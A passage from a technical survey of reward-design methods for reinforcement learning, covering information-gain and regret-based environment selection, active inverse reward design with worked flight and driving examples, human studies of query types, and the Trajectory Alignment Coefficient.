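A designer may learn nothing about the reward from a crowded scene, even if it is hard to drive through. He and Dragan score a scene's difficulty by adding up 1/distance for every vehicle and cone. If the four objects in A are 5, 5, 10 and 10 metres away, A scores 0.6. If those in B are 20, 20, 40 and 40 metres away, B scores 0.15. A designer who tests the hardest scenes first would choose A and learn nothing about the reward. Crowding makes driving harder but leaves the car fewer options, and a scene can distinguish two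 rewards only if the car has a choice.

The gain also shrinks with repetition. Once the belief is 90% and 10%, a second environment just like B brings about 0.21 bits, so an environment that tests a different pair of weights becomes more attractive. A ranking by difficulty doesn't adjust for what earlier environments have shown, and He and Dragan found that it tended to propose similar scenes repeatedly.

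This method can't expose a mistake that every candidate reward makes, because the candidates then all agree and the gain is zero. For example, if none of the features registers ice, no weighting of them will make a car slow down on ice. A designer who happens to see an icy scene can add the feature, in which case He and Dragan recalculate the belief from all the earlier proxies with the extra weight included. But their assistant has no reason to propose that scene.

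### How the assistant chooses the next environment

The space of possible weights is too large for the assistant to compute an exact belief, so it approximates its belief with 500 sample rewards, called particles. When the designer provides a new proxy, the assistant calculates for each particle how likely a designer would be to write that proxy if the particle were the true reward. It then draws a new set of 500 from the existing particles in proportion to these likelihoods. With the two candidates above, it might start with 250 copies of each and have about 450 and 50 after the designer's answer for B.

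Five hundred particles represent the belief coarsely, since even a grid with three values for each of six weights would need 729 points. Basic resampling only copies existing particles, so if none of them is near the true reward, further answers can't move the belief there.

One round of the procedure runs as follows:

1. The designer writes a reward for the current environment or environments.
2. The assistant updates its 500 particles.
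3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development set.
4. For each candidate, it plans what the robot would do under every particle and estimates the information gain.
5. It adds the candidate with the largest gain to the set and shows it to the designer.

In step 4, the assistant must guess what the designer would write. To save computation, He and Dragan assume that the designer would write the true reward. In the first round of the example, this assumption makes no difference, because either answer leaves 0.47 bits. In the second round, it overstates the gain as 0.28 bits instead of 0.21. They report that the shortcut works well in practice.

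The designer can answer in either of two modes. Independent mode follows the divide-and-conquer method of Ratner and colleagues, with a separate reward for each new environment. In joint mode, the designer writes one reward that has to work in all the environments so far, and the update is

P_new(w) ∝ P_old(w) × P(w̃ | w, all environments so far)

The joint formula treats each reward as independent of the ones before it, although every revision also has to work in the earlier environments. It therefore counts evidence from those environments more than once. Suppose the answer for B puts the odds at 9 to 1. The assistant then adds A, where the candidates agree, and the designer submits the same reward again. The formula counts B a second time and raises the odds to 81 to 1, although the designer has supplied no new information.

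Most of the computation goes into planning. With 500 particles and 64 candidate environments, each proposal requires 32,000 plans. He and Dragan could compute them in about four minutes on a rented cloud machine because their simulator solves 500 planning problems at once, at about 158 per second. When it solves them one at a time, it completes 2.57 per second, so a single proposal would take nearly three and a half hours. The speed-up relies on a simulator and rewards with usable gradients. If each plan meant training a policy by reinforcement learning, each proposal would require 32,000 training runs, which He and Dragan call intractable.

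The limit of 64 candidates also restricts what the assistant can find. If one scene in a thousand would expose a fault, a random sample of 64 contains such a scene only about 6% of the time.

### Results with simulated designers

He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified motorway. A car on a three-lane road has to merge into the left lane past two traffic cones and two other vehicles moving at constant speed. Its reward has six weighted features, which cover its speed, control effort, position relative to the target lane, closeness to vehicles, closeness to cones, and how far it strays beyond the fences. The development set contained about 274,000 arrangements of vehicles and cones. The deployment set contained about 91,000, in which the other vehicles tended to start closer to the car.

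In the first experiment, the researchers fixed a true reward and used a program to simulate the designer, writing rewards according to the designer model. They compared choosing environments by information gain, by the difficulty score and at random, then measured regret on 500 deployment scenes. Because some scenes offer much more reward than others, the researchers expressed regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns in each scene.

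Choosing environments by information gain led to significantly lower regret than choosing them by difficulty or at random, in both joint and independent mode. The inferred reward also did better than the simulated designer's own proxy. The runs lasted nine rounds and covered five or six starting points (the main text and the appendix give different numbers). He and Dragan plot the regret as curves but don't list the values.

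They also checked whether the proposed environments were edge cases. For each proposal, they divided the expected regret there by the average regret over the deployment scenes, so a ratio of 3 would mean that acting on the current belief leads to three times the usual regret. Information gain produced the highest ratios. In one of its proposals, the car crashed on an almost empty road with just two other vehicles.

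The comparison with the designer's proxy depends on how careless the simulated designer was. He and Dragan noticed that a simulated designer given several environments soon wrote a reward close to the true one. To keep the designer noisy, they set β to 0.1 divided by the number of environments, while the assistant assumed β = 1 throughout. The inference worked even though it overestimated the designer's reliability at least tenfold, which is encouraging, but a more reliable designer would have left less for the assistant to improve.

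The reward that outperformed the proxy was a set of weights that nobody had written, calculated as the average of the assistant's belief. A team that deploys only rewards written by its own engineers would miss that part of the benefit, though the engineers would still have seen the edge cases.

### Fourteen robotics experts

In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts designed rewards over Zoom for the same motorway, aiming for the driving style they preferred. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features. He and Dragan describe four rounds of design under each of the three methods, with three random seeds. This gives the 36 reward designs they count (4 × 3 × 3), but they don't explain how the designs were divided among the 14 experts. They varied the order of the methods to balance out practice effects.

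Nobody knew the true reward this time, so the researchers could not calculate regret. Instead they wrote seven tests and counted how often the car failed them during a drive:

- exceeding the speed limit
- falling below the minimum speed
- accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting a vehicle
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- driving in the wrong lane while merging

Neither the reward features nor the search for environments used these tests. Information gain led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment scenes. The experts also watched the behaviour their current reward produced in each proposed scene and rated it on two seven-point scales. By these ratings, the scenes proposed using information gain showed worse behaviour than those proposed using the difficulty score.

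This is the best direct evidence that proposed environments help people, but it is limited. The experts all came from the researchers' own institution and worked on a single small task. The seven tests are also a weak substitute for the true reward, as He and Dragan point out. Tailgating passes all seven, and braking hard to avoid an accident fails the comfort test even though most people would want it. In the workshop version, which used 11 features, the only human designers were the researchers, who blinded themselves to which method had produced each scene.

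The experts' ratings partly make up for the weakness of the tests. Some of the scenes they rated worst contained no violations of the seven rules, so counting violations would not have revealed them. In several of these scenes, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which a driver would want to know.

### Stress testing needs a definition of failure

Engineers already use software to search for failures. In automated stress testing, an optimiser varies a scene, for example by changing another vehicle's starting position, until the system breaks a rule the tester has written down, such as a ban on collisions. He and Dragan note that searching by the number of violations is common in industry.

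When a good rule exists, stress testing is simpler and takes less computation, because it plans with only the current reward instead of 500 particles and needs no designer model. The task in the Hungry-Thirsty study came with a correct score, so stress testing would have helped participant P25. A search for the arrangement with the lowest score would soon have placed food and water in opposite corners.

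The tester has to define failure in advance, but Alice could not have written a rule against entering lava. An assistant that seeks information doesn't need that rule. If its candidate reward functions score lava differently and its development set contains a map with lava, it will propose that map, and Alice only has to recognise the bad behaviour.

He and Dragan argue from their near-miss scenes that a violation count can't replace information gain. Their argument is plausible, but they did not run a violation-count search as a fourth method, so we don't know how many faults it would have exposed in the same number of rounds. A designer could also use both approaches, with the stress test covering rules that everyone agrees on.

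Engineers can also write edge cases by hand. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues wrote tests for Overcooked, a cooking game that an agent plays with a partner. They chose situations where the right behaviour is obvious, such as when the partner refuses to move or has left the keyboard. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. One change to the training lowered the average reward but improved the test results, so the average reward was a poor guide to how agents handled edge cases. Like automated stress tests, these tests cover only situations where someone already knows what should happen.

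### Choosing environments by regret

Information gain is an imperfect proxy for good behaviour in deployment, because an assistant may ask about weights that never affect what the deployed robot does. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a method that tries to measure precisely how bad a state is when the system already knows to avoid it.

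Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. Their assistant asks an expert to demonstrate the task in each environment, where He and Dragan ask for a written reward. For every environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current belief. It then picks the environment where even this compromise policy does worst:

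max over M of min over π of E[best return under w in M − return of π under w in M]

The expectation is over the belief about w. In the merging example, expected regret gives the same answer as information gain. Environment A has no regret because one path suits both candidates. In environment B, either path has a 50% chance of losing 2.2 points, so the expected regret is 1.1.

Information gain and expected regret can compare environments very differently when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose the assistant is unsure how much weight to give comfort and collisions, with two equally likely answers for each. One environment would settle the comfort weight and another the collision weight. A mistake about comfort loses 5 points and a mistake about collisions loses 500. With β = 1, the information gain is 0.94 bits for the comfort environment and almost exactly 1 bit for the collision environment,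 so it hardly distinguishes them. The expected regrets are 2.5 and 250. Regret is clearly the better guide here, provided the environments the assistant can choose from resemble those in deployment.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if this worst-case regret falls to zero, the average reward under the belief is optimal in every environment available to the assistant. A robot's actions make no difference in an impossible environment, so such environments have little regret and the assistant avoids them.

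The first test of the method used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the assistant could move obstacles between rounds. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the other two remain unknown however many demonstrations the assistant collects. The assistant located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes by blocking the way to goals it already knew about. Placing obstacles at random did not achieve this, and some of the random mazes had no solution.

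The second test used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that must learn to move (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). Each method received 50 expert demonstrations. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward in environments where the assistant had never seen the expert. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Source of the demonstrations | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
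|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment only | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Using a variety of environments clearly helped in Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing them carefully did not. Random choice did slightly better than careful choice there, though the differences are within the margin of error. Careful choice seems to have helped in the maze and probably in Swimmer, although in Swimmer copying the expert's actions beat every learned reward. So a designer who has tested only one environment may get much of the benefit from adding a few random ones. Careful choice matters most when, as in the maze, something shows up only in certain layouts.

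### Showing invented behaviour

An assistant can show the designer behaviour that no system has yet produced, instead of proposing an environment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, called ReQueST. The assistant learns a model of how the world works from recorded experience and uses it to invent trajectories. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of writing a reward formula, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.

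ReQueST generates four kinds of trajectory. The first maximises disagreement among the networks, which serves a similar purpose to information gain. The second maximises the predicted reward. If the current reward has a loophole, the highest-scoring behaviour will probably exploit it, so the user sees the fault before any system acts on it. The third minimises the predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour. The fourth is as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled.

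The assistant also has to balance information against realism. It maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four objectives, τ is the invented trajectory, and p(τ) is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is. With λ = 0, the assistant may invent impossible events, and with a very large λ it shows only what the model considers feasible. In a simple navigation task, ReQueST needed the freedom of λ = 0. In a car-racing game, it did best when it stayed with feasible behaviour.

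The navigation task shows the advantage most clearly. The agent trained in one corner of a square but started the test in the opposite corner, close to a trap it had hardly ever encountered. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering any, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that showed the user only real behaviour from training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to have this gap between training and test. They also simulated the users, who labelled each state according to the true reward, so the experiments hardly tested whether people can judge invented scenes.

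*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the assistant could learn how it worked. Judging the invented clips then took 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good each moment was. In the version with the edge, the resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Most of those events were the contractors' falls while exploring.

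Even so, Rahtz and colleagues had to repair the reward by hand. They had asked the contractor to draw a curve that rises as the agent approaches an apple. The best policy for such a reward is to walk up to an apple and stand beside it, much as P25's agent stayed at the water. They therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward suddenly drops from a high value, which happens when the agent eats the apple and it disappears. More clips labelled under the same instructions would not have fixed the problem, because the instructions caused it.

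### Recent work in robotics and driving

Some newer methods extend the idea of choosing environments for the information they provide. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that selects the starting situations from which a person should demonstrate whole trajectories, and tests it in gridworlds.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that chooses the environment and the question together. It is meant for delivery robots that have to weigh travel time against things like rough ground. CRED samples several rewards from its belief, trains a policy for each, and looks for the two resulting routes whose comparison would be most informative. An outer search changes the map, for instance by replacing grass with gravel,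 to make the comparison more informative. The person then only has to say which route they prefer.

Assisted Reward Design takes the best of 64 random scenes. CRED's outer search addresses this weakness by using the maps it has already tried to estimate which map is worth trying next. Tung and colleagues report that CRED learned rewards faster than earlier methods in gridworlds and on street maps, and that these rewards carried over to new maps. However, they assume that the robot already has the right features, so CRED has the same limitation as the method of He and Dragan.

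Much recent driving research uses language models to write test scenes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a description into a formal specification. The specification defines which vehicle causes the danger, when the tested car may respond, and what counts as a valid scene. A separate monitor program then accepts or rejects each generated scene. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenes valid. When the researchers removed the ordering of events, 41% of the scenes in which a vehicle cuts in became collisions before the tested car had reacted. Like environment A, such a scene is useless for judging a reward because the car does equally badly under every reward.

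Other systems use failures to decide what to do next. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) analyses where a driving system failed and recommends scenes for further training. In *AED* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for agents that try to cause accidents. People use videos and written criteria for a useful accident to pick the best and worst of these rewards, and the language model then refines the best one. The videos let people notice things the criteria leave out, but the search still starts from somebody's definition of an accident.

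*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a designer's full working loop. A user asks in ordinary language for a scene, such as a quiet junction in Munich with a turning truck. Language models build or edit the scene, run a motion planner in it, and explain the results. The user can then ask for a change, such as more weight on the distance to obstacles, and a language model adjusts the planner's cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. In a test with 400 cases, this tuning raised the planner's success rate from 50.4% to 70.2% and cut collisions from 19.0% to 8.4%.

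That is a large improvement on a known standard. But a car that tailgates to its destination without a crash may still count as a success. The user also has to think of the situations worth testing. PlannerForge doesn't estimate what the user wants, so it can't identify which scene would reveal a misunderstanding.

The two lines of work would complement each other. A language model could generate varied, realistic scenes, and information gain or regret could be used to choose which ones to show the designer. He and Dragan left better ways of finding candidate scenes to future work, but no system from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a language model that generates scenes with a belief about the designer's true reward.

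## Offering the designer a choice between reward functions

An assistant can also keep the environment the same and limit the rewards the designer can choose from. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah, Gleave and Hadfield-Menell, describes an assistant that offers a small set of reward functions and asks which one produces the best behaviour. The assistant uses the answer and the model of the designer from inverse reward design to update its belief about the intended reward, then offers another set. The designer doesn't have to invent weights, and the assistant can ask about behaviour that a designer looking for the best result would never have picked.

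### Alice books a flight

In the paper's example, Alice is writing a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, which is a flight that travels overnight. Her development environment has three flights, and these details fit the example:

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Total cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
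| $7 | 0 | Yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice first gives each dollar a weight of −1, and the program buys the $6 flight. She notices that the $7 flight is better because it is nonstop, so she adds a weight of −5 for each stop. The program now buys the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about red-eyes, but adding the missing weight of −3 would have led to the same purchase, so she could not detect the omission in this environment. The next time, the program buys a cheap red-eye when she would have preferred a daytime flight.

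Inverse reward design would treat the red-eye penalty as uncertain. Alice's choice of the $7 flight would show only that the penalty is probably below $6, since she would have preferred the $8 flight if the penalty were higher. Asking her again for the best reward would produce the same answer.

The assistant therefore offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and would lead the assistant to buy the $6 flight. The other penalises only red-eyes and would lead it to buy the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, but the $8 one is slightly better, with a total cost of 13 rather than 14. When she picks the second reward, the assistant learns that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $2 to her.

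### Measuring what a question is worth

The assistant chooses the query Q with the largest information gain, calculated as

gain(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the designer will answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew the true reward, because designers sometimes pick the worse option. The difference between the two is the same quantity that He and Dragan use to choose environments, written in terms of answers instead of beliefs.

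Suppose the assistant considers it equally likely that Alice's red-eye penalty is $3 or zero, and that β = 1. The model predicts that she picks the $8 flight 73% of the time if the penalty is $3 and 12% of the time if it is zero. The assistant therefore expects her to pick it about 43% of the time, so the first term is 0.98 bits. The second term is 0.68 bits, which leaves a gain of 0.30 bits. If Alice does pick the $8 flight, the assistant's belief in the $3 penalty rises from 50% to 86%.

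Now suppose the assistant offers two reward functions that would both lead it to buy the same flight. Alice can only guess, so the first term is one bit. The second term is also one bit, because knowing Alice's true reward wouldn't help predict a guess. The gain is therefore zero, but an assistant that used only the first term would prefer this useless question to the one about red-eyes.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in volume removal, a popular method for choosing pairs of robot movements to show people. Volume removal aims to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible with each answer. The paper proved that no question scores higher on this criterion than one with identical options. The method can also choose questions whose options are too similar to tell apart. If a robot's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second,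 asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range, but few people could see the difference. Information gain avoids such questions because its second term is high when the designer is likely to be unsure of the answer.

### Why poor options are informative

If ten rewards lead to ten different behaviours and the designer never makes a mistake, asking the designer to name the best reward gives at most 3.3 bits of information, because there are only ten possible answers. Asking the designer to compare the rewards in pairs can reveal the whole ranking, which gives up to 21.8 bits because there are about 3.6 million possible rankings.

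The rest of the ranking matters because the best option may be unavailable after deployment. If Alice's nonstop flight is sold out, the program needs her ranking of the other flights to choose the next best one.

As with the lava, no choice between reward functions would reveal Alice's dislike of red-eyes if only daytime flights were on sale. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their method with one that designs environments.

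### Discrete queries and feature queries

A discrete query is a list of complete reward functions. Finding the best list takes too long, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five rewards from a pool of 100. The assistant instead builds the list greedily. It starts with a random reward, then repeatedly adds whichever reward raises the information gain most until the list is full, which takes about 400 evaluations.

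The assistant plans the behaviour for each reward in the pool beforehand, so it doesn't need to plan between questions. The designer model also takes less computation than in ordinary inverse reward design, because its normalising term covers only the rewards in the query. The small pool limits which questions the assistant can ask, but the assistant can still draw conclusions about the much larger set of candidates that its belief covers.

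In a feature query, the assistant fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest. Mindermann and colleagues imagine an interface where Alice moves a slider and watches how the behaviour changes. Suppose the slider controls the red-eye penalty and the price weight stays at −1 per dollar. With the weight for stops fixed at 0, the program buys the $6 flight if the penalty is below 2 and the $8 flight if it is above 2. Alice prefers the $8 flight, so she moves the slider past 2. With the weight for stops fixed at −5, the program buys her favourite flight at any penalty below 6, so she has no reason to move the slider if it starts at zero.

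The fixed weights therefore determine what the assistant can learn from the answer. The assistant chooses the adjustable features greedily and tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent, which takes at most a few seconds per query on one graphics processor. To calculate the information gain, it treats each slider as having a small number of settings, such as nine for a single slider or three each for three sliders.

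### Results with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simple domains. In the flight domain, each environment had 100 flights described by 20 randomly generated features. In the other, the agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, and had to get close to "hot" objects and stay away from "cold" ones. The assistant asked 20 questions in one development environment. The researchers then measured regret in 100 new environments, where the agent planned using the average reward under the assistant's belief.

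The first experiment compared query sizes, with the options chosen at random. Larger queries did better on the first question because they were more likely to include a good reward function. But after as few as five questions, small queries overtook full inverse reward design, which offers every reward function at once. By then the assistant had mostly found the best behaviour in the development environment and needed comparisons between the other behaviours.

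Choosing the options by information gain led to much lower regret than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty shrank. Lists built greedily did as well as the best of 10,000 random lists. Feature queries with a single adjustable weight also worked well. They worked best when the assistant chose both the feature and the fixed weights, but choosing only the feature and setting the other weights to zero was nearly as useful and took much less computation.

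In another test, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for combinations of features, while the queries contained only weighted sums. For example, Alice might mind a layover more on a red-eye than on a daytime flight. A weighted sum can't express that preference, but it can still select flights for her to compare, and the assistant learns from which one she prefers. Feature queries beat both random queries and full inverse reward design at recovering these rewards. When the assistant wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident in its belief but had high regret.

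All the designers in these experiments were simulated, using the same designer model as the assistant, with β = 0.5 in both. The results therefore show that the method works if designers behave exactly as it assumes. This is a weaker test than He and Dragan's, in which the assistant overestimated the designer's reliability. Mindermann and colleagues warn that β may need tuning for each application. In the flight example, if Alice clicked on the wrong option once, an assistant that assumed β = 5 would assign a 99% probability to her not minding red-eyes.

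As in He and Dragan's experiments, the agent acts on average weights that nobody wrote, and here those weights may also be hard to check. Alice could easily read three weights and notice that one concerns red-eyes, but hundreds of quadratic terms would be much harder to check.

### Asking about several environments at once

In 2023, Liampas extended the method in *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*. The assistant collects environments into batches, chooses one query for the whole batch, and asks the designer to answer it separately for each environment. It carries its belief over to the next batch, so it can learn about features that earlier environments didn't contain. The robot meets these environments in use, so much of the help comes after deployment. Liampas added a cautious planner to limit the damage while the assistant is still learning.

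In a 12 × 12 gridworld, the original method came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch version identified it after six queries with five environments each, or after one query with ten environments. A designer would have to give one answer per environment, or 30 answers in the first case and 10 in the second, so the reduction in work is smaller than the number of queries suggests. When new features appeared in every batch, the batch version needed about 40 answers.

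Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch of environments, based on total performance across the batch, but the belief never converged on a reward. A reward may be the best option in one environment and the worst in another, so a single answer is ambiguous.

The best of the four cautious planners Liampas tried values each state at its mean reward minus the variance across candidate rewards. In the lava example, if a square of lava is equally likely to be worth 0 or −10, the mean is −5 and the variance is 25, so the planner values the square at −30, which is worse than either candidate. The result depends on the scale of the weights, since doubling them all doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. With a strong enough penalty, the robot stays near its starting point and ignores its goal, which he calls blindness to success.

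He also simulated the designer's answers. He thinks real people would find it very hard to judge a reward function by its weights, and suggests showing them the resulting routes with the important differences highlighted.

### When people find the choice hard

No later study seems to have tested active inverse reward design with human designers. A 2023 survey, Ijju's *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, does not list choosing between reward functions in its table of query types. The available evidence from human participants comes from related tasks.

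The closest study is probably by Muslimani and colleagues, in which practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without other information. In the merging example, an answer with that accuracy would provide only 0.07 bits of information instead of 0.53, so the assistant would need roughly eight times as many answers. Mindermann and colleagues want designers to judge the behaviour a reward function produces instead of its formula, which should be easier, but they did not measure how much easier.

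Some choices are hard even when the designer can see the behaviour. Two rewards may differ in many weights, so that one produces smoother driving and the other a safer distance, and the designer has to decide which fault is worse. Alice's two flights differ by only $1 in total cost to her, and at β = 1 the model gives her a 27% chance of choosing the wrong one. Longer lists reduced regret substantially in the simulations, but Mindermann and colleagues assumed that people choose as well from a long list as from a short one, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. The designer model also assumes that the other options on the list don't change what people want.

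Feature queries avoid some of these difficulties by changing only a few things at a time, but this advantage probably shrinks as the number of sliders grows. In a user study of image-generation software, *GANSlider* (2022) found that with more sliders, people felt less confident and had more trouble deciding which one to move and how far.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interactive Reward Tuning* that comparing two options at a time wastes people's ability to spot promising candidates in a large group. Their tool for tuning reward weights therefore starts with an overview of many candidates and lets the user zoom in on the interesting ones. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a similar idea with groups of behaviours. Experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time than with pairs, and the resulting policies earned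 an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs. The best policy earned over 2,500, so a few very good results may account for much of that difference. Still, a good display may matter more than keeping the list short.

### Comparing rewards or comparing behaviours

Most research on choosing questions for people asks them to compare two trajectories without mentioning rewards. Mindermann and colleagues give four reasons for asking about rewards instead:

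- There are usually far fewer plausible rewards than possible trajectories, so a good question is easier to find.
- A designer who understands the features can set the weights directly.
- One feature query can cover hundreds of rewards without overwhelming the designer.
- Every behaviour on offer is the best one for some reward, so it should make more sense to the designer than a random trajectory.

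These arguments are reasonable, but no one has tested them by comparing reward queries with trajectory comparisons in a study with real people. Reward queries also take more preparation, because the assistant must work out the behaviour that every reward in its pool produces before it asks the first question, whereas a trajectory comparison can use existing recordings.

Trajectory comparisons also have much stronger evidence from human studies. Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about simulated tasks and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks where they saw the final behaviour, they also preferred what the robot had learned from those questions. The same paper gives a rule for when to stop asking,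 which would also suit reward queries. The assistant subtracts a penalty for the designer's time from each question's information gain, and stops when the penalty outweighs the gain for every question.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people rated how strongly they preferred one of two robot movements on a scale. The assistant again learned faster from questions chosen by information gain than from random ones. But the best rule for choosing questions may depend on the task. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), an assistant needed 958 random questions to predict preferences with 10% error, or 563 chosen by information gain. Another rule, called Boundary Lookahead, reduced the number to 413, which would still be a lot to ask of one designer.

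An assistant that asks the designer to compare behaviours still needs a model of how the designer chooses. It usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, which also depends on how good a position the agent ends up in, fits people's choices better. For example, a car that finishes a clip facing an open road may look better than one that has covered more distance but is about to get stuck. The assumed model also affected how well the learned reward functions worked, so the wrong model can lead to a worse reward function even when the designer's answers are good.

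*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses comparisons of behaviour to address a problem very like Alice's red-eyes. Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about the person sitting nearby. The assistant looks for neglected features, which are those the person handled inconsistently across the demonstrations. It discards its belief about these features, keeps what it has learned about the other relevant ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. The assistant is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it tends to ask about them. It also tells the person which feature to pay attention to.

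In simulations, the revised belief led to 13% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Twelve people then tried the method with and without the revised belief, and with and without the explanation. The revised belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload.

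However, participants didn't clearly prefer having the explanations. One wasn't sure how much importance to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. The simulations suggest this concern is justified. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first. The reward then got worse as the questions continued, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

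The study tested how to ask about a known gap, not how to find one. Merker and colleagues told the participants all four goals and gave the assistant the correct neglected feature. Alice's assistant would have to discover for itself that red-eyes matter.

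## Scoring a draft reward against human judgements

Choosing between two reward functions is easier with a measure of how well each matches what a person wants. Muslimani and colleagues introduced such a measure in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks recordings of behaviour from best to worst, and a computer ranks the same recordings by the return the draft reward gives them. The TAC measures how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for identical rankings.

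Muslimani and colleagues envision projects that pair a domain expert, who recognises good behaviour but can't write a reward function, with a practitioner who can write one. The expert ranks the recordings once. The practitioner can then score each new draft by adding up its rewards over the recordings, without training a new policy.

### Counting pairs

The calculation takes the recordings two at a time and sorts the pairs into groups:

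- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number that tie under the reward but not for the person.
- Y is the number that tie for the person but not under the reward.

The score is then

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

This is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so a reward that matches the person's judgement on 80% of pairs scores 0.6. The person doesn't have to compare every pair, because the formula uses only the comparisons they made.

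Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with the driving reward from Knox's slides, which gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked, −50 for crashing and an average of 4 for the gamble that ends in a crash one time in ten. The reward's order is therefore arriving, the gamble, staying parked, crashing. A person would probably rather stay parked than take the gamble, and would agree with the rest. Four options make six pairs, of which five agree and one disagrees:

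TAC = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

A simpler reward, which gives 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else, shows how ties affect the score. Under this reward, the gamble is worth 0.9, while staying parked and crashing tie at 0. The reward orders four of the six pairs as the person does, reverses one and ties one, so the score is 3/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55.

The score counts every pair equally, however serious a mistake on that pair would be. The first reward makes only one mistake, but that mistake would put a dangerous car on the road. A ranking of 12 recordings has 66 pairs, and reversing one of them would still leave the score at 0.97. Regret would measure how much true reward is lost because of the mistake, but calculating it requires knowing the true reward.

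### Rescaling and shaping

Two rewards that rank all behaviour in the same way should receive the same score. The TAC does not change when a designer multiplies every weight by the same positive number. It also does not change when the designer adds a constant to the reward at every step, provided the trajectories never end. With γ = 0.99, for example, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to every return.

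Potential-based shaping leaves the TAC unchanged if the two trajectories in every pair have the same starting state, or the same probabilities of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that without this condition, some shaping function would reverse a comparison. Shaping also preserves the order of policies under the same condition.

Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in kilometres. Over an endless trajectory, shaping adds the starting distance to the return, so a car that starts 5 kilometres away gains 5 points and a car that starts 2 kilometres away gains 2. If the closer car's drive scored 1 point higher before shaping, it scores 2 points lower afterwards, although neither car's driving has changed. The designer should therefore ask people to compare drives that start in the same place.

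The proof covers only infinite trajectories. When a recording stops, the return still includes the discounted potential of its last state. With γ = 0.99, 13% of that potential remains after 200 steps. A designer who uses shaping can avoid the problem by scoring the reward before adding the shaping terms.

### Measures that need the true reward

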